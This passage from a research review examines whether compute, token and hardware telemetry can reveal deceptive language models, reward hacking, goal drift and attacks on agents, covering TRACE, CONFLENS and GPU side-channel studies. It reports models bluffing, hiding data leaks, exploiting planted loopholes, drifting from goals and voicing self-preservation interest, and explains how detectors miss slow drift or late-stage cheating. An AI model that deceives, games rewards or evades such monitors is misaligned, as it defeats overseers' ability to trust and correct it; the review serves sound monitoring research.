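The evidence on unprompted deception is thinner. In *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had 18 language models play simple games for points. In the main game, Matching Pennies, the model and its opponent each choose A or B. The model gets 20 points if the choices match, and the opponent gets 20 if they differ. The model chooses first, in secret, and sends a message to the opponent, who then chooses. A model that has chosen A can gain by announcing B, because an opponent who believes the message will choose A to avoid a match.

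In the prompt, Taylor and Bergen told the model to earn as many points as possible and did not mention lying. Each model played each version of the game 144 times. Human raters and a separate language model labelled the messages, and a message counted as a misrepresentation if it named the option the model had not chosen.

All 18 models misrepresented their choice in at least some versions, and the highest rates in Matching Pennies were around 50 per cent. Eleven models misrepresented their choice significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in a version where every outcome scored zero. Eleven also did so significantly more often when the message came before the opponent's choice than when it came too late to matter. The misrepresentations were therefore not just random mismatches between choice and message.

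Four of the models were reasoning models: two sizes of GPT-OSS, Magistral Small and a version of Qwen 3. After finishing their planned analyses, Taylor and Bergen compared the length of these models' chains of thought, measured in words. All four models wrote significantly more when they went on to misrepresent their choice. Taylor and Bergen also searched the reasoning for words such as "trick", "mislead" and "pretend", but the results were mixed after they adjusted for its length.

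This result deserves more weight than its place at the end of the paper suggests, because the models did not have to interpret a liar's role and were not told to give a false answer. In both experiments, GPT-OSS-120B produced longer reasoning when it deceived. Taylor and Bergen suggest that a conflict between training for honesty and training for effective reasoning may have lengthened this reasoning, which is similar to one of the explanations Morales and colleagues give.

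But an operator cannot infer from a significant difference how often a single long chain of thought would end in deception. Taylor and Bergen also do not describe holding the game constant in this comparison. Misrepresentation was more common in some versions than in others, so part of the difference may arise because those versions took more thought to play. Longer thinking could also lead to deception, since a model that happens to think for longer may be more likely to find an advantageous bluff.

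The deception also served the prompt's goal of winning points, and bluffing is a normal part of a game like this. A system that deceives its operator about a hidden aim might have more to plan and conceal, or it might have decided on its story long before.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of concealment: unfaithful chains of thought, which omit information that influenced the answer. As Morales and colleagues note, these were longer than faithful ones in the experiments. However, an unfaithful chain of thought is not necessarily a lie, because a model may omit an influence without aiming to mislead the reader. A hard question could also make a chain of thought both long and incomplete.

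### Lies that save words

Visible answers can be shorter when they are deceptive. In a research hackathon report, Bakkireddy and Bakkireddy (2024) found that GPT-3.5-turbo's deceptive outputs contained fewer tokens than its truthful ones. GPT-3.5-turbo is not a reasoning model, so they could count only the tokens in its answers.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of how leaving out a fact can make a deceptive reply shorter. In the paper's experiments, a model receives background facts, including a sensitive one that it may hide, and then a question from a user. In the example, an activist asks how preparations for a protest against a company are going, and the model has been told that her personal data has leaked to that company. The truthful reply mentions the leak and is 83 words long. Two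 deceptive replies leave it out and are 54 and 34 words long. The three replies came from three separately trained versions of the same 70-billion-parameter model, so they illustrate the mechanism but are not evidence about average lengths.

A model can deceive in few words by leaving something out. A truthful reply about a data leak has to explain what leaked, how it happened and who has the data, while a reply that hides the leak can skip all of that. Inventing something can take more words, especially if the lie needs supporting detail. Whether a deceptive answer is longer or shorter than an honest one therefore depends partly on whether the model hides a fact or makes one up.

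Hollinsworth and colleagues' example does not contradict Morales and colleagues' result, because the two concern different tokens. In Morales and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, every visible answer was a single letter, so only the reasoning could vary in length. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not study reasoning models, so any difference in length in their protest example had to be in the answer itself.

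A reasoning model that deceives by omission might think for longer and then write less. Suppose the payments agent uses 300 reasoning tokens and 500 output tokens to report honestly that its fix failed, but 600 reasoning tokens and 200 output tokens to hide the failure. Both total 800, so an operator who looked only at the total would see no change. Separate counts would show that reasoning tokens doubled and output tokens fell by more than half. Operators looking for deception in token data should probably record both counts.

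### Longer reasoning and greater honesty

Yuan and colleagues found that longer reasoning made models more honest. This is harder to reconcile with the other results because it does concern reasoning tokens. It also differs from the pattern in people. Yuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people became more honest under time pressure and less honest when they had time to deliberate, which fits the finding that people take longer to lie. In models, longer reasoning accompanied lies in some experiments and honesty in this one.

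The experiments varied different things, which explains much of the conflict between their results. Morales and colleagues told the models whether to lie and measured how long they reasoned. Yuan and colleagues mostly told the models how long to reason and measured whether they recommended honesty. Yuan and colleagues propose that models have a stable tendency towards honesty. This could explain both results, because a model told to lie would have to keep overriding that tendency, which takes tokens. Morales and colleagues also consider the two results consistent for this reason.

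Another part of Yuan and colleagues' work suggests how the two patterns could occur together. They took dilemmas in which the model's immediate answer differed from its answer after reasoning, cut the chain of thought off after each sentence, and made the model answer at once to see which option it favoured at that point. Models that ended up recommending deception switched between options more often while reasoning and settled on their final answer later than models that ended up recommending honesty.

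If a model stops reasoning soon after it settles on an answer, its deceptive answers should follow longer chains of thought. Giving every answer more time could still reduce the total number of deceptive ones. This explanation would fit both Taylor and Bergen's result and that of Yuan and colleagues, but it is a conjecture, because models may keep writing long after they have settled.

The effect of reasoning length also varied between models. Gemini 3 Flash, the most capable model Yuan and colleagues tested, became more honest when it reasoned, but its honesty was almost the same at low, medium and high reasoning levels. For a model like that, reasoning length might be a poor indicator of honesty.

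Yuan and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the final recommendation from the reasoning, after removing any ending that gave the decision away. The remaining text averaged nearly 1,000 words. Gemini was right about 97 per cent of the time when the model recommended honesty, but only about 53 per cent of the time when the model recommended deception, which is roughly what guessing would achieve. Many of the chains of thought that led to deception read like balanced lists of pros and cons. A token count would be most useful in cases like these, where the recommendation is hard to predict from the text, but only if deceptive chains of thought differ in length from honest ones on the same dilemma.

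## Does cheating take a model less effort?

Reward hacking may reduce compute use, because a model that finds a loophole can skip the hard part of its task. By contrast, the models that Morales and colleagues told to lie usually reasoned for longer.

Models seem to cheat more when cheating is easy. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on the word game Wordle, using a computer that also held a file with the solution. There were six difficulty levels. At the lowest, the file was trivial to find and read, and at the highest, it was encrypted and buried in a crowded directory tree. The average cheating rate fell steadily as the difficulty rose. Two of the models cheated in every run at the easiest level and in none at the others.

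*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect in training. The researchers put the answer to each maths problem in the prompt, either directly or as a small calculation, such as 3×3+3 instead of 12. The model took longer to learn to exploit the calculations than the direct answers, but it eventually earned nearly the maximum reward in every version.

### How TRACE works

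Wang, Joshi and colleagues built a detector on this idea, called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It is aimed at implicit reward hacking, in which the chain of thought looks like honest work and never mentions the loophole. TRACE measures how much of the chain of thought the model needs before it can get the reward. It has four steps:

1. Take a finished response and cut its chain of thought at several points.
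2. At each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
3. Estimate the expected reward at that cut. For maths, the researchers sampled five answers and took the share that earned the reward. For code, they generated one program and took the share of tests it passed, or gave it full marks if it used a loophole in the scoring.
4. Plot the expected reward against the percentage of the chain of thought kept, and calculate the area under the curve. This is the TRACE score.

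The invented rewards below are for two responses to the same maths problem, one honest and one that copies a leaked answer.

| Chain of thought kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Cheating response | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Joining the points with straight lines divides the area into four strips, each 0.25 wide. The two end points count half:

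Honest: 0.25 × (0/2 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 1.0/2) = 0.275

Cheating: 0.25 × (0.6/2 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.0 + 1.0/2) = 0.9

If the reward jumped from 0 to 1 at a single point, the area would equal the share of the reasoning after that point. A score of 0.9 therefore corresponds roughly to a model that needs only the first tenth of its reasoning, and 0.275 to one that needs nearly three-quarters. If both chains of thought are 400 tokens long, the effective effort is about 40 tokens for the first model and 290 for the second, even though their token counts are the same.

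Wang, Joshi and colleagues set TRACE's threshold at the model's average score before training, when they assume it does not yet cheat. At that stage, the model mostly succeeds on the easiest problems. Training should enable it to solve harder ones, which should take more reasoning and give lower scores. TRACE therefore flags any response that scores above the old average. If that average were 0.35 in the example, TRACE would flag the cheating response and pass the honest one.

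### How well it detected planted loopholes

The researchers trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, on maths and coding problems with planted loopholes. Some loopholes were in the prompt. Maths prompts gave the correct answer before the question, disguised as a problem number, and coding prompts included the solution with an instruction not to use it. Other loopholes were in the scoring, which accepted as correct any negative number in maths or any program containing the word "else" in coding.

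The researchers labelled a response as hacking if the model got the problem right with the leaked answer but wrong when they planted a false one. To detect hacks that used scoring loopholes, they marked the same answer again with a correct scorer.

TRACE scored higher in maths and coding than chain-of-thought monitors, which are language models that read the reasoning and judge whether it is honest. The scores are F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). When a 3-billion-parameter model had learned to use leaked answers, TRACE reached nearly 1.0 in maths, while the monitor levelled off near 0.7. In coding, TRACE held at about 0.6 and the monitor stayed below 0.1. When only part of the maths training data had a loophole, TRACE rose above 0.8.

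F1 depends on how common cheating is in the test set. If half the responses are hacks, a detector that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, for an F1 of 0.67. A score of 0.6 may therefore be fairly weak or quite good. The maths result is much stronger, but the loophole there was very simple, with a leaked answer in front of every question.

TRACE could also help to find an unknown loophole. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model to compare them. The model identified the leaked problem numbers, though the prompt had made this easier by explaining that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question. Even with that help, the model did not find the loophole when the responses were grouped by the chain-of-thought monitor's verdicts.

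### Cheating without writing less

The most important result for compute monitoring is that chain-of-thought length did not distinguish the cheating model from the honest one. Length changed in much the same way in both models during training. Only the TRACE score rose sharply when the cheating began.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives actual word counts. The maths problems again had leaked answers. In the multiple-choice logic problems, hacking meant reaching the right option through reasoning that GPT-5 judged faulty.

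| Task and training step | Words, hacking responses | Words, honest responses |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, step 5 | 441 | 431 |
| Logic, step 10 | 410 | 394 |
| Maths, step 5 | 299 | 288 |
| Maths, step 10 | 282 | 292 |

The differences are between 2 and 4 per cent, and the last is in the opposite direction, so they would be almost useless to an operator.

The examples in Wang, Joshi and colleagues' paper help explain why cheating saved so few words. One model worked through a chess puzzle and got 2, then changed its answer to 0, the number planted in front of the question. This kind of "self-correction" did not occur without the hint, so the cheating probably added text. Another model wrote out a full solution to an equation and got 22, then added a minus sign and answered −22 because the scorer accepted negative numbers.

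The prompts also asked the models to show their work, and the reward did not depend on length, so a model had little reason to write less once it knew the answer. Training that penalized length might produce shorter hacks. The 1.5-billion-parameter coding model dropped its chain of thought without being asked to when it learned to exploit the "else" loophole. TRACE cannot score such a response because there is no reasoning to cut, but a count of reasoning tokens would have fallen to zero.

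### An active test

TRACE needs extra model runs, so it cannot work from usage data alone. Checking one maths response takes 25 extra answers, five at each of five cuts in the chain of thought. The operator must be able to see the chain of thought, cut it and make the model continue from there, so companies that rent a model with hidden reasoning cannot use TRACE.

The operator also needs the reward function, including its flaws, to know whether an early answer would have earned the reward. Developers have that function during training. After deployment, the company in the payments example could perhaps use its software tests, but it would have no comparable score for a market report. For a long agent task, the operator might have to restore the files and programs to their state at each cut, since the agent may have changed them.

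*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2026) introduces CONFLENS, a method that doesn't need a reward function. It also forces an answer after each step of reasoning, but it measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on one next token. High concentration early on suggests that the model has already committed to an answer. CONFLENS took 0.2 to 0.4 seconds per query, compared with about 4 seconds for TRACE, with similar accuracy in maths and somewhat better accuracy in coding. The researchers set the alarm thresholds for both methods using labelled examples, which an operator facing an unknown loophole would not have.

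The detector in *hacktrace* (2026) comes closer to passive monitoring. It uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes, so it needs no extra run of the model. But it learns to recognise cheating in those numbers from labelled examples, and it does not measure how much computation the model did. The main tests covered only two models, each with 8 billion parameters.

### Where the test breaks down

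An honest model can get a high TRACE score if the task is easy. For example, a model may know the answer to a simple sum at once but still write out the working. If its rewards at the five cuts are 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, its score is 0.975, higher than that of the cheating response in the example. Tasks with only a few possible answers can also lead to high scores, because a model can guess. Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed that models relied less on their chain of thought when trained on multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles.

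Training can also teach a model to overthink, or keep reasoning after it has the answer. This raises its scores even on honest work. The researchers suggest measuring the increase on problems known to have no loophole and adjusting the threshold, but they did not test this. If the model already cheats before training, the threshold will instead be too high, and later cheating may stay below it.

In later comparisons, TRACE was less accurate than in the best original results. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three small models, including one from Meta's Llama family. They used hidden hints and flawed scoring, as in the original study, and added an open hint that told an ordinary model a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain number.

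| Kind of loophole | TRACE's AUROC, maths | TRACE's AUROC, coding |
|---|---|---|
| Open hint | 0.70–0.81 | 0.60–0.68 |
| Hidden hint or flawed scoring | 0.87–0.95 | 0.65–0.76 |

TRACE did worse on the open hint, the only one of these cases in which nobody had trained the model to use the loophole. This matters for monitoring because deployed systems may also come across a shortcut for the first time while working.

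Wang, Pham and colleagues, one of whom also worked on the original paper, measured an F1 of about 0.6 for TRACE in logic and coding. They also used TRACE to select honest responses for further training. In maths this helped a little more than selecting at random. In coding, the model's true accuracy fell from 19.6 to 15.4 per cent, about the same as with random selection.

Both follow-up studies found that TRACE was weaker when a model was only beginning to cheat. In Wang, Pham and colleagues' maths experiment, TRACE's F1 was at most 0.53 in the early training steps. This limits its value as an early warning, even for a developer who has everything needed to run it.

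Penalising high TRACE scores in training might make the problem worse. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that a model would learn to cheat only after a full-length chain of thought, which would keep its score low. They have not tested that either.

### When longer reasoning goes wrong

Giving a model more time to reason usually improves its answers, but performance can also fall as reasoning gets longer, a pattern called inverse scaling in test-time compute. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) produced this pattern with trivial questions in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probability puzzles and ask how many fruits there are.

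They varied reasoning length in two ways. In "controlled overthinking", they asked for more or less reasoning. In "natural overthinking", they let the model decide how long to reason, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The second method is more relevant to monitoring because it compares long and short responses to the same question, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the result.

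When models decided for themselves how long to reason about prompts containing five distractions, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from about 70 per cent in its shortest responses to about 30 per cent in its longest. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100 per cent to between 85 and 90 per cent, and that of OpenAI's o3 was more stable. Adding distractions also made the reasoning longer, although the question was no harder. Unusually long reasoning can therefore indicate a confused model that is trying to do what the user asked.

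Gema and colleagues also asked models about safety-related attitudes. Claude Sonnet 4 expressed more interest in self-preservation when it reasoned for longer, while other models showed different patterns. These were only stated preferences, which the model had no opportunity to act on. In Yuan and colleagues' dilemmas, longer reasoning made models more honest, so its effect appears to depend on both the model and the behaviour.

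Whether cheating takes less effort may also depend on what the model learned before it started reasoning. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) compared direct answers with extended chains of thought. In partly misaligned models, the longer reasoning came with more of the internal activity associated with reward hacking. It did not introduce misalignment in aligned models, and the difference shrank in models already thoroughly misaligned. An alarm based on reasoning length and tuned on one of these models could behave quite differently on another.

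### Small hacks in long jobs

Most of the experiments above used single questions, but in a long agent task the hack may be a tiny part of the work. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) includes 169 records of AI agents doing research, all of which contain reward hacking. The median record has 264 commands, one of which is a hack, and the median share of hacking commands is 0.6 per cent. If all commands used similar amounts of compute, the hacks would be very hard to detect from the total.

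That estimate has two weaknesses. The researchers themselves inserted the hacks into 128 of the records, because agents rarely cheated when told not to. The share counts only the commands that carried out a hack, not the honest work the hack replaced. An agent that invents the result of an experiment might use one command in place of hundreds.

Even a full list of an agent's actions may reveal little about whether it cheated. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026), a small detector trained on actions alone had an AUROC of 0.76, and most of the information that identified hacking was in the agent's written reasoning. Total tokens or GPU hours contain far less detail than a list of actions, so a detector that used only those totals would probably do worse.

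Task length can also hide the compute that cheating saves. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) gave agents chains of linked tasks and found that cheating generally became more common as the chains grew, with a sharp rise at five tasks. Longer chains also use more compute, whether or not the agent cheats.

In a hypothetical set of 100 short jobs and 100 long ones, an honest short job takes 10,000 tokens and an honest long job takes 50,000. Cheating always cuts a job's tokens by a fifth, but the agent cheats in 2 of the short jobs and 20 of the long ones. The jobs with cheating then average about 37,000 tokens and the honest jobs about 28,000. An operator who pooled all the jobs would conclude that cheating uses more compute, although it reduced the tokens used in every job where it occurred.

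## Does goal drift show in an agent's resource use?

Goal drift develops over a long task, so measuring it requires following an agent for many steps. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) does this with a simulated stock market.

### A trading agent with two goals

The agent manages a portfolio at a fictional firm. Its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context, sets a "system goal", such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. In each time step, which represents one quarter, the agent receives new prices and buys or sells stocks through tool calls. Some stocks suit the system goal and others suit a competing goal, such as maximizing profit.

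In some runs, the researchers pressured the agent for 30 quarters with news of rivals' success and emails from unhappy stakeholders, but nobody directly ordered it to change its goal. In other runs, the system prompt told the agent to pursue the competing goal for a while, as a step towards the system goal, and then switch back. The researchers scored the 10 quarters after the switch, with or without added pressure.

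They compared each run with a baseline run that had no pressure and no temporary goal:

Drift through action = φ(run) − φ(baseline), with the sign reversed

Drift through inaction = ψ(run) − ψ(baseline)

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in stocks suited to the system goal, and ψ is the share of its final portfolio that remains in stocks suited to the temporary goal. Negative scores count as zero. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into low-emission stocks in the baseline and 60 per cent under pressure, its action score is 0.2. If high-emission stocks make up 5 per cent of its final portfolio in the baseline and 45 per cent after a switch, its inaction score is 0.4.

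All four models drifted to some extent. When they were under pressure and the system prompt simply stated the goal, action scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the goal of low emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the goal of profit. A more forceful prompt, which described the goal as the agent's only goal, significantly reduced drift.

Switching goals was harder, even with the forceful prompt. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a temporary phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted through action in 240 runs and drifted only slightly through inaction, even after 64 quarters. Across the models, drift scores were consistently higher for inaction than for action, so agents were more likely to keep the wrong stocks than to buy more of them.

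These models date from 2024. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested newer models in the same trading simulation and found that most kept to their goal under pressure. Many still drifted when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. A company could create that situation by giving the start of a long job to a cheap model and the rest to a better one.

### What drift would cost

None of the studies discussed here tests whether compute use alone predicts drift, so its likely effect is a matter of inference.

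Buying a high-emission stock takes the same kind of tool call as buying a low-emission one, and about as many tokens. Failing to sell uses slightly fewer. In Arike and colleagues' experiment, 64 quarters took just over 90,000 tokens, or about 1,400 per quarter. If the agent keeps five holdings it should sell, and each sale would take 100 tokens including the tool's reply, it uses 500 fewer tokens, about half a per cent of the run.

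Other kinds of drift make an agent do extra work. Arike and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that is supposed to change only certain files but gradually moves into forbidden directories. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines drift more broadly, as a temporary subgoal dominating the overall goal. For example, an agent that checks other agents' answers might reject correct ones because it gives too much weight to avoiding errors. According to the paper, such drift uses resources on actions that contribute little to the task. That is plausible, but it follows largely from the definition's focus on unproductive work. The claim would not apply to a trading agent that efficiently buys the wrong stocks.

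| Form of drift | Probable effect on compute use |
|---|---|
| Buying the wrong stocks | Almost none |
| Keeping stocks it should sell | Slight decrease |
| Leaving its budget uninvested | Decrease |
| Editing files outside the assignment | Increase |
| Rejecting correct answers | Increase |

A drifting agent might also use tokens to weigh one goal against the other. The 2025 experiment could provide little evidence about this because none of the four models it tested was a reasoning model.

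Asking an agent what its goal is may work better than measuring its compute use. Arike and colleagues asked each agent this after the runs that combined a goal switch with pressure, and the models that drifted more also named a wrong goal more often. The question takes very few tokens. These agents answered it openly, as Young's gardener Alpha did, but a deceptive agent might not.

### Longer runs, more drift and more compute

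Drift scores rose with the length of the temporary phase, and total compute also rises with it. The two will therefore correlate even if they have no other connection, as with reward hacking in longer jobs.

Let C be a run's total compute, L its length, and D a marker that equals 1 if the agent drifted and 0 if it did not. Their covariance, which is positive when C and D tend to rise together, has two parts:

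Cov(C, D) = E[Cov(C, D | L)] + Cov(E[C | L], E[D | L])

The term E[Cov(C, D | L)] measures how compute and drift vary together among runs of the same length, and it must be nonzero for a drift detector to work. The rest of the covariance comes from length alone and is positive whenever longer runs have both more compute and more drift.

Total token use can correlate with goal drift simply because longer runs use more tokens and drift more often. Suppose an agent drifts in 5 of 50 runs lasting 16 quarters and in 20 of 50 runs lasting 64 quarters, and every quarter takes 1,400 tokens whether or not the agent has drifted. Using total tokens to detect drift gives an AUROC of 0.70 across all 100 runs, but 0.5, no better than chance, among runs of the same length. The token count adds nothing to the run length, which the operator already knew. A fair test would compare drifted and faithful agents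 on the same task at the same step, since harder tasks can also use more compute.

Context length does not seem to cause much drift by itself. Arike and colleagues replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower than in the original runs, except in Claude 3.5 Haiku's inaction scores. When they instead filled the phase with examples of the agent giving meaningless replies, drift increased with the number of examples. They suggest that agents tend to continue patterns in their context, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. The results of *Inherited Goal Drift* also suggest that drift depends on what the context contains, which a token count does not measure.

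### Long interactions and deception

*LH-DECEPTION* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that deception correlated with the length of an interaction. In the simulation, one model works through 14 linked consulting tasks for a startup while another supervises, grading each attempt and allowing up to three per task. Random events, such as missing data or investors threatening to withdraw, add pressure. Afterwards, a third model reads the whole history and labels each attempt as deceptive or not. Its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a Cohen's kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

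The share of deceptive attempts ranged from 21 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 to 79 per cent for DeepSeek V3-0324. Across the 11 models, it tended to rise with the number of attempts needed to finish the tasks (correlation 0.72). Because the sample is small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the correlation is wide, from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Xu and colleagues attribute the correlation between interaction length and deception to weaker competence. A model that struggles with the tasks needs more attempts to satisfy the supervisor and has more failures to hide. If they are right, interaction length is a sign of how capable the model is and only indirectly of how deceptive it is.

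Deception could also lengthen the interaction because of how the experiment was designed. The supervisor is instructed to grade work below the pass mark when it discovers severe deception, so the model usually has to try again. Deception can also go unpenalised if the supervisor doesn't notice it. The auditor flagged 76 per cent of GPT-OSS-120B's attempts, yet the supervisor's average satisfaction with that model was 0.31, above the pass mark of 0.2 and not far below Claude Sonnet 4's 0.38. An operator who watched for repeated attempts might therefore miss models that deceive the supervisor successfully.

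An operator usually has one model and wants to know which of its runs to investigate. A correlation across 11 models does not show that any one of them deceives more in its longer runs.

### What agent telemetry detects

Detectors that use agents' logs have had some success, though researchers have mostly tested them on faults and attacks, not on agents with misaligned aims. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, studied 2,823 agent runs. At each step, the detector receives:

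- a list of numbers representing the text, including what the tools returned
- four measures of how unexpected the model's own tokens were
- details such as the action taken, the length of the output and any error.

The detector trains only on healthy runs and learns to predict each step from the ones before. It then keeps a running total of its prediction errors for each group of measurements:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − κ)

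Here z(t) is the standardized error at step t, and κ is an allowance for normal variation. The detector raises an alarm when the highest total passes a threshold. Dubey set the threshold so that about 5 per cent of the healthy runs used for calibration would trigger an alarm, then inserted faults into other runs.

| Inserted fault | Share of cases detected |
|---|---|
| Repeating the same steps | 48–100% |
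| A cascade of tool errors | 17–100% |
| Goal drift | 66–86% in four of five datasets |
| Malformed data | 5–50% |
| Wrong document | 0–20% |

The result for goal drift is of limited use because it concerns abrupt changes of goal, and gradual drift matters most here. Every detector that relied on step-by-step prediction errors missed slow drift. For example, if κ, the amount subtracted from the error at each step, is 0.5, a sudden change with a standardized error of 4 raises the running total by 3.5 at once, but slow drift with an error of 0.4 at every step never raises it above zero.

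The successes also provide little evidence about compute. Removing the four measures of unexpected tokens left the AUROC unchanged to three decimal places on four datasets, but those measures describe how predictable the text is, not how much computation produced it. Dubey left latency out of the released version because it depends on the machine. That version kept output length but used it alongside the text and the actions, so its contribution is unclear. Adding features that check the content of tool results had a much larger effect, raising detection of corrupted content from 27 to 58 per cent.

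The detector also needed a new baseline for each deployment. When Dubey calibrated it on one model and used it on another doing the same tasks, its AUROC was 0.53 and it flagged 75 per cent of healthy runs. Recalibrating on the new model raised the AUROC to 0.89. The detector ranked runs no better than chance on a small set of failures that arose without an inserted fault.

Dubey also had a language model judge a sample of cases from their text. It detected all 21 cases of goal drift but only 18 per cent of cases where the agent had received corrupted content. Reading the log requires an extra model call, but for detecting drift it seems a better use of compute than counting tokens.

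### Resource features against text features

*LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct comparison. It used an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct normal data, to monitor systems in which several agents work together. Data that the autoencoder reconstructs badly are probably unusual. One version used resource and activity measurements, such as token counts, running time and the number of tools used, another used the text the agents wrote, and a third combined the two.

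The anomalies were hallucinations (false statements a model makes without intending to mislead), biased answers and three kinds of attack. Direct prompt injection puts malicious instructions in the user's request, indirect prompt injection puts them in outside material such as a web page, and memory poisoning plants false information in a database the agents consult. Half of the test logs contained an anomaly, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

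| Anomaly | Accuracy, resource features | Accuracy, text features | Accuracy, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 76% | 72% | 77% |
| Bias | 59% | 61% | 66% |
| Direct prompt injection | 71% | 82% | 80% |
| Indirect prompt injection | 94% | 91% | 94% |
| Memory poisoning | 52% | 72% | 48% |

Resource features did best on indirect prompt injection, but that attack lured agents into following one deceptive link after another to exhaust the system, so it is unsurprising that the extra work showed up in the measurements. The hallucination result may also overstate how well these features work, because Solomon and colleagues built that test application partly to illustrate effects such as longer running times.

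Memory poisoning is more like the trading agent's purchases of the wrong stocks, because retrieving a false document takes about as much work as retrieving a true one. Resource features were close to useless here. They flagged 75 per cent of the harmless logs, and adding them to the text features made the detector worse. Operators therefore cannot assume that adding compute data to a working text monitor will help.

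### The order of an agent's actions

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector that learns from harmless runs in what order an agent normally calls its tools, and under what conditions. It uses no resource features. In a simulated clinic, for example, an agent should look up a patient's symptoms before choosing a department, and should not send a patient with foot pain to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

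The anomalies were malicious sequences of tool calls that the detector had not seen before, and familiar sequences in which the researchers had slightly altered the request or a tool's reply. The best version of the detector was 96.5 per cent accurate in the clinic. Its accuracy fell to 71 per cent without the step that divides a run into short standard sequences, and to 91 per cent without the learned conditions.

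Liu and colleagues also tested the detector on simulated attacks at a technology company, where it caught 132 of 140 altered sequences. In one attack, an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities wrote its report before running the checks the report was supposed to describe. All five stages of the job still ran, though out of order, so the total compute could have been much the same as in a normal run.

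Totals can also hide anomalies when some abnormal runs are shorter than harmless ones and others are longer. In the researchers' own dataset, harmless runs in the clinic scenario averaged 4.7 tool calls, malicious sequences 3.4 and slightly altered ones 6.6. In a second scenario, where the agent submitted purchase requests, the averages were 9.0, 7.3 and 10.2. The two kinds of anomaly were equally common, so together they averaged 5.0 calls in the clinic and 8.7 in purchasing. An operator who compared only these combined averages with those of harmless runs would have seen little difference.

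## Can hardware measurements show what a chip is being used for?

A cloud provider that cannot see an agent's log can still take measurements from the chips. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) uses nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs: processor and memory utilisation, memory in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the rates of data entering and leaving the chip. Software can read them once a second without measurably slowing the chip.

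A Rogowski probe, a loop that fits around a power cable, can also measure the electricity supply from outside. It responds to the magnetic field of the current in the cable, and picks up changes in the current but not its steady level. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, used one to take about 10 million readings a second from a single NVIDIA H200, a data-centre GPU. The probe gives one very fast signal, compared with nine slow ones from the counters.

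### Why different work leaves different traces

Training repeats three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change to improve the result, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimizer update then changes the parameters. Inference, the use of a finished model to answer queries, needs only the forward pass. For the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier estimate, the backward pass raises the total from about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations per token in inference to 4.2 × 10¹¹ in training.

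A busy chip can run close to its power limit in both training and inference. Training takes three times the work per token, but in inference the chip processes more tokens in the same time. On one GPU, Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations that involved no training, and in 101 of them (35 per cent) the number of calculations per byte of memory moved was in the range typical of training. A classifier therefore needs to look at how the readings change over time.

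Gargiulo and Kulp found that the optimizer update is what most distinguishes training. They expect memory speed to limit this phase, which leaves the calculating units with less to do and makes the current dip briefly. Inference has no optimizer update, but it has its own patterns. Reading a prompt keeps the calculating units busy, while generating an answer depends more on memory speed. Requests also arrive irregularly, so server load tends to come in bursts.

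Cryptomining usually puts a steady load on a chip because the mining program repeatedly guesses the answer to a numerical puzzle. *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (2019) describes this as consistently heavy computation and presents a detector that reads performance counters, which count low-level events such as executed instructions. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) presents a GPU detector that uses NVIDIA's built-in readings, though its tests covered legitimate mining programs and not live malware.

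In *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) recorded counter readings from NVIDIA L40S GPUs running simple stand-ins for several kinds of work.

| Stand-in workload | Average power | Reported utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 45 W | 0% |
| Training | 349 W | 99.7% |
| Inference | Below 90 W | 0% |
| Mining | 87 W | 0% |
| Copying data off the chip | 34 W | 0% |

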